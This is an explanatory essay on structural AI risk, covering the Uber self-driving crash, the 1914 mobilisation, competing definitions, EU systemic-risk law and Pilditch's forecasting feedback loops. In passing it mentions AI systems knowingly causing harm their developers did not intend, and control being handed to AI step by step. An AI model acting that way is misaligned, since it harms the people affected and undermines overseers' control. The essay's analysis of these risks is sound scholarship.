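# Structural Risks: How Many Factors Combine to Cause Harm, and How Risks Depend on One Another

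## Accidents, misuse and the conditions behind them

To take a structural perspective on risk is to explain a possible harm by the conditions that made it likely as well as by the last event before it. Those conditions may be incentives, rules, technologies or the balance of power between rivals. The perspective entered the study of artificial intelligence when two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that researchers were paying too much attention to whoever or whatever failed last.

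Suppose a delivery van has worn brakes. The brakes are a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. The *risk* is the possibility that the van will fail to stop, and a full description of it covers what could happen, how likely that is and how bad it would be. One wet morning, the driver brakes late and the van hits a parked car. The late braking is the *proximate cause*, the last event or act before the harm. A *causal chain*, a series of events in which each makes the next more likely, led to the collision: the driver skipped a service, the brake pads wore thin, and the stopping distance grew. The driver skipped the service because the contract pays by the parcel and pays nothing for a day at the garage. That contract is a *structural factor*, a feature of the situation that makes harmful choices or events more likely no matter who is acting. A new driver on the same terms would have the same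 reason to put off the service.

### Accidents and misuse

In 2019 most writing on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, such as by faking a video of a politician or turning a drone into a bomb that finds its own target. Accident risks come from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", for instance when designers give a system the wrong objective. It deliberately tied the subject to practical engineering rather than to speculation about superintelligent machines.

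Dividing risks into accidents and misuse is useful because each category suggests remedies. People worried about misuse look for ways to keep dangerous capabilities from those who would abuse them, such as reviewing research before publication. People worried about accidents try to make systems robust, so they do not fail badly in new circumstances, and interpretable, so engineers can see why they behave as they do.

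Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who divide risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step of the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then focuses on the same step, with governments writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing those at fault. The chain is often much longer, which gives policymakers more places to intervene. The two categories also leave out some harms, because a technology can make a situation more dangerous even when it works as designed and its users mean well.

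The idea spread quickly, though in an altered form. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as three kinds of risk an organisation has to manage. It cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last, although they had written of a "perspective" to complement the other two. Scholars still dispute whether structural risk is a category at all.

### Agency and structure

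Social scientists use *agency* for what particular people or organisations choose to do, and *structure* for the environment and incentives within which they choose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrasted the two through the "what if" questions people ask when they focus on one or the other. Someone thinking about misuse asks what would have happened if the malicious person had had different motives or no access to the tool. Someone thinking about accidents asks what would have happened if the engineer had been more patient or more competent. Both questions concern one agent, whose better conduct would have made the harm much less likely.

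The structural perspective assumes instead that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche. Investigators can look for the event that triggered it, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep, since on a steep enough slope some other event would have triggered an avalanche anyway.

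Suppose the delivery firm runs 100 vans and, to use invented figures, a van whose driver skips services has a 2 per cent chance of a brake-related crash each year, against 0.5 per cent for a serviced van. If the contract leads every driver to skip services, the firm should expect two such crashes a year. If one driver is persuaded to have the van serviced, the expected number falls to 1.985. If the firm rewrites the contract so that every driver does so, it falls to 0.5. The one conscientious driver cuts the danger from that van by three quarters, which matters to the people on that round, but barely changes the firm's total. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim is about totals of this kind. It also covers a case not included in the arithmetic, in which the firm dismisses a careless driver and hires another on the same contract.

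### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask both how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions and how the existing situation affects the way people build and use AI.

AI could contribute to harm without a malfunction or an obvious abuse. Suppose it helps those who attack computer networks more than those who defend them. A government that fears an attack then has a reason to break into its rival's networks early, and the rival has the same reason. Even if each wants only to protect itself, a crisis between them is then more likely to escalate. Some analysts have a similar worry about nuclear deterrence. AI may also cause economic harm. If its returns grow with scale, it may favour big companies and so concentrate markets. It may make replacing workers with machines more attractive, and it may erode privacy by making personal data cheaper to collect and easier to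 sell.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking for such effects by asking whether a new technology makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, or adds to uncertainty or misunderstanding between rivals. They also proposed asking whether it creates a trade-off between safety and performance, or between private gain and public harm.

Influence in the other direction, from the situation to the technology, matters most for harms that at first look like plain accidents. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the organisations now building AI face the same structural dynamics that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, however capable AI systems become. Normalization of deviance means that a group gets used to departing from safe practice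 because nothing has gone wrong yet. Because the three cases were chosen for ending in disaster, they can show what this drift looks like but not how often it ends badly, so a single case with a full public record is worth following closely.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49.

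In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their main example of structure acting on AI. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Nine months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account on several points. Its reconstruction of the last seconds is as follows.

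| Seconds before impact | How the software classed Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then travelling in the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed for one second |
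| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the path | An audible alert and a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The human operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected something in good time, but the software did not work out where it was going. Each time the classification changed, the program discarded the object's earlier positions and started again, so it could not detect the steady path of a person walking across the road. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's analysis is narrower. It found that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for the possibility that they might intend to cross mid-block.

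Accounts differ most on the braking, partly because the car had two braking systems. Uber's own software could brake in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert, slowed gently and relied on the operator to brake harder. At 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, stopping at the permitted rate takes at least 27 metres, but only about 23 metres remained when the software recognised the emergency.

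The other system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system running and ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

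The simpler story, that engineers turned off one emergency brake, probably comes from the NTSB's preliminary findings of 2018. According to Urbanism Next's summary of them, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described pressures involving a new chief executive and comparison with competitors, but neither appears among the NTSB's findings. The evidence for pressure inside the company comes from journalists. According to Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, Business Insider found that managers had pressed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* says its reporters spoke to half a dozen people who worked at Uber on the day of the crash and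 checked their accounts against emails and internal documents. Uber's executives called the coverage sensational, though the chief executive also told staff, "We have screwed up." Pressure is a plausible motive and has some support, but it is the least certain part of the example.

The structural reading does not depend on that point, because the NTSB documented other conditions. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could cover. The remaining operator had to watch a machine that seldom failed, which people are known to do poorly. The woman at the wheel in Tempe had completed the route 73 times. On the night of the crash her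 phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and Arizona did not require it to apply for permission to test.

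The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient supervision of testing. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which could have saved Herzberg's life. But 18 other operators had already done something similar, so replacing one operator with a more careful one would not have changed the rest of the fleet. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the event "was not an accident", since everything about it was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

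Uber's changes afterwards went well beyond the operator. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert supervisors when the driver looks away, and set up a safety department. The factory brake had been disabled because of a technical conflict with Uber's own system, so its engineers moved their radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. This allowed the brake to stay on.

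### Railway timetables in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example, the outbreak of the First World War, shows influence in the opposite direction, from a technology to the situation decision-makers face. By 1914 the European powers planned to move their armies by rail. Ham explains in *War by train timetable* that generals believed the first army to reach the front would win. Because the train schedules interlocked, a government could not easily mobilise in part or pause halfway. So even a state that wanted only to defend itself had a reason to mobilise fully as soon as a neighbour seemed about to, although the trains ran as planned and nobody misused them.

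The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strong version of the argument, calling the war "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Historians have never agreed on this. Stevenson (1999) turned Taylor's phrase into a question in *War by timetable?*, and a forum in H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) still called the matter "vexed". One view discussed there is that Germany was reacting to Russian moves, and that Russia and France knew the risks they were running. If governments understood what mobilisation would bring and ordered it anyway, their choices explain more of the war and the timetables less. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged the debate, but they needed only the weaker point that a technology could have such an effect without failing or being abused. The case is therefore better read as a description of a mechanism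 than as proof that it operated.

### The two claims

The structural perspective involves two separate claims about risk. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024), a study of organisations that use language models to help with forecasting and planning, states that many risks are "a function of myriad interrelated factors" and that they "may be interdependent themselves".

The claim about factors is that a single harm often results from many connected conditions, none of which would have been enough alone. The claim about interdependence is that the occurrence or level of one risk can change the probability or severity of another, or that two risks can share a cause. The Tempe crash gives some support to the first claim but provides little evidence about the second, since nothing in the record shows that the crash made any other harm more likely. If Taylor was even partly right,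 the crisis of 1914 supports both, because each country's mobilisation raised the chance of the next.

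## Is structural risk a kind of risk or a way of examining any risk?

What we can sensibly say about structural risk depends on whether the term names a class of risks. If it does, we can count the risks in that class, ask whether any of them has happened yet, and put a team in charge of them. But if structure is a way of examining any risk, the useful question is how much structural factors contribute to a particular danger.

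### Structure as a perspective

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that structure is a perspective on risk. They had been confused about where the category of structural risk ended. If an AI developer skimps on safety mechanisms for commercial reasons and its system then fails, most people would call the result an accident, but it also has a structural cause. They accepted both descriptions, so analysts can look for the incentives behind accidents and misuse as well as behind harms that are neither.

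They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural, because any such risk could be analysed structurally. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects or its control over its future.)

Another reason is that the shares of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose ten delivery vans crash in a year. Nine of the crashes would not have happened if the drivers' contract had made the firm pay for servicing, and eight would not have happened if the driver had braked sooner. The contract then accounts for 90 per cent of the crashes and late braking for 80 per cent. These shares total 170 per cent because at least seven crashes needed both causes. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how important structural causes are for a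 given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

They did identify two groups of risks that the perspective reveals, matching Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. One group is AI risks with structural causes. It includes the Uber crash, and researchers releasing a language model because they need publications and reputation, after which someone uses it to mass-produce misinformation. It also includes stories in which competent companies and governments hand control to AI systems step by step because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals.

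The other group consists of risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI helps to cause. For example, AI might speed up work in a dangerous area of biotechnology, and someone might then use the results to do great damage without using an AI system. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. The misinformation case involves malice, for instance, though the gradual handover of control needs neither malice nor incompetence.

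In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone allowed that a writer could define a class of risks in which structural causes are especially important. The writer would have to say they were doing this, and the class would have vague boundaries.

### Structure as a class

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) calls structural risks "a distinct category". The 2025 revision defines them as "the dynamics that arise" when people develop advanced AI and deploy it in society, including incentives, inequalities of power and feedback loops. This is an odd definition of a risk, because a dynamic is a process that may or may not end in harm. Read literally, the definition counts market pressure on a developer as a risk, but that pressure is better described as a cause of the risk that the developer's system will fail.

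Kilian divides the class into three parts:

- **Prior structural causes.** A social condition comes before the AI hazard, as when competition leads a developer to release a model before testing it thoroughly.
- **Prior AI system causes.** An AI system comes first and changes society. His main example is the software that selects what people see on social media, which he holds partly responsible for political polarisation.
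- **Harmful feedback loops.** Companies hurry to stay ahead of each other, governments invest more in AI for the sake of national security, and the investment makes the companies hurry more.

Kilian took the first two parts from Clarke and added the loops himself. But he also writes that "all structural risks involve complex feedback loops". If so, loops cannot distinguish one part of the class from the others. He admits that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others. He keeps loops as a separate category because he thinks some of them are the main drivers of catastrophic risk. That is a good reason to study loops, but we still can't tell from it which cause came first. In the example of companies and governments, the answer depends on where the analyst starts.

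Kilian sees three drivers behind all three parts: trust, power and incentives, each together with its opposite, such as distrust or the loss of control. He traces them at several levels, from individuals and organisations to states and the world. He applies the labels loosely. He lists a company that bypasses safety standards because of market pressure under trust, where most readers would expect incentives. He places a state that rushes AI into its armed forces for fear of a rival under power in one passage and under both incentives and power in another. The drivers work better as prompts for an investigator than as separate categories, and Kilian seems partly to agree. He concedes that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective", and he ends by putting them under one umbrella with accidents and misuse.

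Researchers at Google DeepMind have a narrower class. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They distinguish four areas:

- misuse, in which a user deliberately has the system do harm;
- misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm its developer did not intend;
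- mistakes, in which the system does not know it is causing harm;
- structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact.

Shah and colleagues define a harm as structural if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Dafoe is one of the paper's authors, and the definition uses his and Zwetsloot's "what if" question to decide which harms count as structural. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps, and that they chose the areas to group risks with similar remedies. They leave structural risks out of the rest of the paper because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply.

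Some statements about structural risk make sense only if it is a kind of risk. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical". These are the risks that could arise when many similar agents replace human operators and act faster and more alike than people would. Someone who treats structure as a way of examining any risk could not say that structural risk has yet to materialise, because the 2018 Uber crash already had structural causes.

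*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists risks from interacting AI systems as their own entry, but one anonymous participant thought them "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk.

### Accident, misuse and blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized the older division of risks into accident and misuse rather than the new term. He objected that calling a catastrophe an accident suggests nobody could have predicted it, which excuses the people who built the technology, while calling it misuse suggests that someone malicious intended it. He expected something in between, such as reckless or negligent deployment by people willing to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit.

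He also wrote that "the large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, and in the next line recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer. Taken literally, his estimate is the kind they had ruled out. He may have meant that structural causes matter a great deal in most of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, a claim they could accept as meaningful.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who heard only of accidents would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives for developers to be less careful.

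Steven Byrnes, another participant, wanted to keep a word for catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI did not want, because newcomers often assume that someone must have caused the disaster on purpose. But he agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries each use AI to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their operators asked, and neither country has to have been a "bad actor".

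Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of words. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested more precise terms from law, and Krueger's post includes a slide on the same subject, adapted from one by Henry Ashton.

| Legal term | The person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm (roughly, misuse) |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
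| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of it |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of it |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

The scale covers the cases between accident and misuse, where Krueger locates most of the danger. But it grades one person's state of mind, so structure is not a further step on it. A van driver who knows the brakes are worn and skips the service anyway is reckless, whatever the contract rewards. The contract explains why the other 99 drivers are reckless too. An investigator can therefore blame the driver and still recommend a new contract, which partly answers Shah's worry.

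The clarifications' author later became less attached to the label. In a comment on the post, they wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and that sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" responsible felt unnecessary and confusing.

### Three cases

The definitions agree about some harms and disagree about others, as three invented cases show.

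| Case | Clarke and Whittlestone | Kilian | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm knowingly cuts testing under market pressure | An AI risk with structural causes; perhaps an accident too | Prior structural cause | Not structural if proper testing of this one system would have prevented the harm |
| A lone attacker uses an openly released model | Misuse, with structural causes if incentives led to the release | Prior structural cause, prior AI system cause, or both | Misuse |
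| People lose their privacy though nobody does wrong | A risk outside AI that AI partly causes | Prior AI system cause | Structural |

Suppose a firm knows that its model needs two more months of testing, but a rival is about to launch. The firm releases the model anyway, and a fault that the tests would have caught injures some users. In law this looks like recklessness. Kilian gives almost the same case as an example of a structural risk. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is not a structural risk, because better safety controls on one system would have prevented the injuries.

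The answer may change if we ask how likely it is that some firm will release a faulty model this year. Had this firm waited, the rival would have faced the same temptation, so one firm's caution, like one van driver's, might hardly change the overall risk. A court deciding who should compensate the injured users needs to know about this particular event, while a regulator deciding whether to set a minimum testing period for every firm needs to know about the overall risk.

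The pressure can also act without anyone making a conscious decision. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards failure. The structural factor is then present even though nobody has been reckless.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, and one person uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. Shah and colleagues would call this misuse. The remedies they list for misuse include monitoring users and restricting access, but a developer can do neither once strangers have the weights. Kilian adds that people can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, and that the developer cannot recall a dangerous version. The decision to publish therefore matters more than anything the developer does afterwards.

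Kilian could place the attack under two of his headings. He discusses the custom of open release as a prior structural cause, and the way AI lowers the skill an attacker needs as a prior AI system cause. Clarke and Whittlestone focus on how much changing the incentives to publish would reduce the danger. If five other developers have already released equally capable models, one developer's restraint would achieve little. The legal scale gives two results for this one event because the attacker acted with intent, while the developer's position depends on what it knew or should have known.

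For the last case, imagine that cheap face recognition leads hundreds of shops to install cameras. Every camera is lawful and works as designed, but after a few years nobody can cross the town without leaving a record. By all the definitions, this is neither an accident nor misuse, and no single shop could restore the lost privacy by taking down its camera. Even the legal scale is of little use, because each shopkeeper may know that a camera takes a little privacy from passers-by, but none of them causes the whole loss.

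The choice of definition matters for a developer that, like Google DeepMind, leaves structural risks to other institutions. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would leave the loss of privacy to others but remain responsible for testing its own models. Under Kilian's, it could leave all three cases to others, including the untested release, which it could have prevented itself. Treating structure as a perspective avoids this problem, because a structural cause is then no reason for anyone to disregard a risk.

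### Structural and systemic risk

People also confuse structural risk with systemic risk. Scott Emmons, commenting on Krueger's post, asked where "structural" came from, because the related work he knew used "systemic". "Structural" describes the causes of the harm, whereas "systemic" describes its extent.

The term "systemic risk" came to AI from finance. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal study of the EU's AI Act, quotes Kaufman and Scott, who define it as the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in single parts of it. Such a breakdown is evident when most of the parts move together, as when many banks get into trouble at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) adds that such a collapse may be improbable. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, extended the term to other systems on which society depends, including health,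 transport and telecommunications. Risk researchers also stress effects that spread beyond the source of the harm and are hard to trace and predict.

A risk can therefore have structural causes without being systemic. The delivery contract makes crashes more likely, but the road network keeps working despite them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI and the environment, separates the two ideas by reserving "systemic" for large harms that cross sectors. It lists "structural conditions" (the economic, political and technical contexts that shape AI) as one level of the explanation.

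EU law gives "systemic risk" another meaning. Point 65 of *Article 3*, the AI Act's definitions as published by the European Commission, limits the term to a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the models improve. The 2026 amendments left point 65 unchanged.

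Whether a risk is systemic under this definition depends on how capable the model is. A leading developer that cuts its testing may create a systemic risk in the legal sense, but a smaller firm with a weaker model does not, even under the same market pressure. The shops' cameras fall outside the definition if their software only recognises faces, no matter how much privacy the town loses.

Carey points out other ways the Act departs from the financial meaning of systemic risk. A financial collapse spreads through links inside the financial system, whereas many harms the Act covers would come from how a model interacts with society. The Act also classes a model as either posing systemic risk or not, with no degrees in between. Carey argues that because the Act attaches the risk to models, a product built on one may cause widespread harm without proper oversight.

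### If every risk is structural

Clarke and Whittlestone hold that analysts can examine any risk structurally, and Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. A sceptic may object that a concept which covers every risk explains nothing. The objection is sound if structural risk is treated as a kind of risk, because a category that included nearly every AI risk would be of little use for deciding which to tackle or how.

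It is weaker against the perspective, because looking for structural causes everywhere does not mean finding important ones everywhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made their claim only about "many situations", and the answer to the "what if" question behind it can be no. Suppose the delivery firm already pays its drivers for days at the garage, and 99 of the 100 have their vans serviced, but one skips the service out of laziness. With the same invented crash rates as before, the firm should expect 0.515 crashes a year. Replacing the lazy driver would lower the figure to 0.5, but changing the contract would not lower it, because the contract already rewards drivers for having their vans serviced.

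The test depends on who counts as the agent. The contract is part of a driver's situation, but the firm chooses it, and in the original example the firm alone could have prevented most of the crashes by changing it. But if customers always pick the cheapest carrier, a firm that pays for servicing may lose its rounds to firms that don't, and their drivers will have about as many crashes. The pressure is then structural for the firm as well, and a rule that binds every carrier would do more good than one firm changing its contract.

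## How many factors combine to produce one harm

The delivery contract never causes a van crash by itself. The danger it adds depends on how it combines with other conditions, such as worn brakes and a wet road, and the way to calculate that danger differs a good deal between kinds of combination.

### Chains, joint causes, amplifiers and loops

Probabilities multiply along a causal chain. Suppose a driver who skips services has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with thin brake pads, and a van with thin pads has a 5 per cent chance of a brake-related crash in a year. Multiplying these gives 2 per cent, the crash rate for unserviced vans in the earlier example. Halving either number halves the risk, so a firm that can't persuade its drivers to book a service could still halve the risk by catching half of the thin pads at the depot.

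*Joint causes* are conditions that do little harm alone but a lot together. The Tempe crash combined a software failure, a distracted operator and a disabled factory brake. Herzberg might well have lived if any one of these had been absent. Engineers install several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If three safeguards fail independently, each on one trip in 100, all three fail together on one trip in a million. If the company then runs short of money and each safeguard fails on one trip in ten, all three fail together on one trip in 1,000, making an accident a thousand times more likely.

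An *amplifier* increases a harm that something else starts. For example, an overloaded van hits harder in a crash than an empty one. If overloading doubles the damage in each crash, it doubles the firm's yearly damage however many crashes there are, and so adds nothing in a year without crashes.

A feedback loop returns to its starting point. Each crash raises the firm's insurance premium, the firm saves money by cutting the garage budget, more vans go unserviced, and there are more crashes. Let *g* be the fraction of the original change that comes back after one pass round the loop. If one extra crash leads to half a crash more, that half leads to a quarter, and the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … approaches 2. In general the total, *T*, consists of the original change plus *g* times the total, so *T* = 1 + *gT*, which gives

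*T* = 1/(1 − *g*)

times the original change. At *g* = 0.5 the total is twice the original change, and at *g* = 0.9 it is ten times. At *g* = 1 or more, each pass adds at least as much as the one before, and the total grows without bound until something else limits it, such as the insurer refusing to cover the firm.

The total is most sensitive to *g* when *g* is near 1. Cutting *g* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, from 10 to 5, whereas cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 only lowers the total from 1.25 to 1.11. Strong loops also take longer to reach their full effect. With *g* at 0.9, the first ten terms add up to about 6.5, so measuring the harm at that point would miss about a third of it. In a balancing loop, *g* is negative. If each crash prompts inspections that prevent half a crash on average, *g* is -0.5 and the total is 1/1.5, or two thirds of the original change.

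### The premises of Pilditch's trap

All four kinds of combination appear in the "reasoning under uncertainty trap" that Pilditch described in 2024. Reasoning under uncertainty means selecting and combining incomplete or unreliable information to judge what is likely to happen. Governments do it when they plan housing policy, and companies do it when they choose a strategy. Pilditch worried that organisations would use language models that do this work badly, and that the results would lead them to rely on the models even more.

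Pilditch began with the premise that people find such reasoning hard. Forecasting tournaments measure the difficulty. For each question, organisers subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability the forecaster gave, and square the difference. The average over many questions is the forecaster's *Brier score*. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. He cites an average of 0.259 for ordinary entrants, slightly worse than always saying 50 per cent. *Superforecasters*, the most accurate 1.5 per cent or so of some 14,300 entrants, averaged 0.166.

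Tournament questions are easier than many real ones because they have a deadline and a clear answer. Pilditch was more concerned with what planners call wicked problems. People disagree about how to state these problems, each attempted solution changes the situation, and no test can settle whether a decision was right. For example, a minister who tries to make housing cheaper cannot see how the same decade would have gone under a different policy.

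His second premise is that organisations increasingly want AI to help. Earlier forecasting tools required training and changes to how teams worked, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot. He cites 2023 surveys in which a quarter of senior executives already used AI tools at work, and 5 per cent of executive users reported using language models for forecasting.

The third premise was that nobody had shown the models to be good at forecasting. Pilditch relied on a result published by Schoenegger and Park in 2023, that OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than a forecaster who always gave a probability of 50 per cent. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces a later forecasting benchmark, also cites this result.

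Pilditch also argued that some of the difficulty would remain whichever model was used. He calculated that three variables with ten possible values each give 10¹²⁰ possible worlds, far too many for any computer to check. That figure seems to count every conceivable rule linking the variables. His own formula for the number of possible states multiplies the number of values each variable can take, which gives only 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. His stronger argument is that forecasters do not know which variables they have left out, and more computing power cannot identify them. But this limits human forecasters too, and he accepted that an AI could beat them without coming close to perfection.

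### Seven factors and the arrows between them

The trap centres on a short causal chain in which people use an AI tool for a forecast, some forecasts are wrong, and wrong forecasts cause harm. Pilditch adds seven factors, each of which acts directly on the chain and strengthens at least one of the other factors.

| Factor | Strengthens | Acts directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that give little feedback | Misplaced trust, loss of skill, convincing output, uptake | Uses and errors |
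| Misplaced trust | Loss of skill, convincing output, uptake | Uses |
| Loss of human skill | Misplaced trust, convincing output, uptake | Uses and errors |
| Output that grows more convincing but no more accurate | Misplaced trust, loss of skill, uptake | Uses and errors |
| Wide uptake | Misplaced trust, loss of skill, similar decisions | Uses |
| Similar decisions | Errors that spread | Errors and cost |
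| Errors that spread to linked problems | Lack of feedback | Cost |

Pilditch illustrates the factors with a government office that forecasts world politics. World events are so complex that nobody can tell whether last year's advice was right. Analysts try a language model and come to trust it because its answers are plausible and nothing contradicts them. The office then sees less reason to pay for slow human analysis, so the people who might have caught a mistake lose practice or leave. New versions of the model write more persuasively, but because nobody checks their forecasts, they may not be any more accurate. Other offices adopt the model for fear of falling behind, and everyone else takes their choice as evidence that it works.

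When many offices share an adviser, they start to make similar decisions. Pilditch imagines two neighbouring countries whose governments are both advised to acquire the same piece of land. Both value it highly and neither backs down, so they end up in a conflict. Errors can also spread from one field of policy to another. For example, a government that wrongly expects a pandemic might cut itself off from trade, then run short of a food it used to import. The shortage makes the future harder to predict, which worsens the office's original problem.

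The story contains loops of several lengths. In a short one, trust increases uptake, and each new user reassures the rest. The longest runs through every stage, from lack of feedback to the food shortage and back. Misplaced trust is a joint effect, because it requires both plausible answers and a lack of correction. Similar decisions are an amplifier, because they increase the harm from an error already present in a forecast.

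Pilditch expected the harm to accelerate, but he didn't specify how strong the links are, and the outcome depends on their strength. The harm grows for a while and then levels off if the loops together return less than the whole of each change (*g* < 1), but keeps growing until something stops it if *g* is 1 or more. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, drew on research in fields including medicine, journalism and defence to make a similar map, in which badly judged trust, loss of capability and unclear responsibility feed one another. Their model is also a conceptual one for others to test, so its agreement with Pilditch's makes the map more plausible but doesn't measure any of the links.

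### Why the harm multiplies

Pilditch calls the harm multiplicative because it is the product of three quantities: the number of uses, the share of uses that go wrong, and the cost of each error. In an invented example, an office uses a model for 1,000 decisions a year, 10 per cent of them go wrong, and each error costs £10,000, so the yearly loss is £1 million. If each quantity rises by half, to 1,500 decisions, a 15 per cent error rate and £15,000 an error, the loss rises to £3.375 million, or about 3.4 times as much. A manager who looked at only one of the three would expect the loss to rise by half.

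This increase could happen without a feedback loop if three separate causes each raised one quantity once, and the loss would then stay at £3.375 million a year. With the loops, the quantities could keep rising, because this year's uses help cause next year's.

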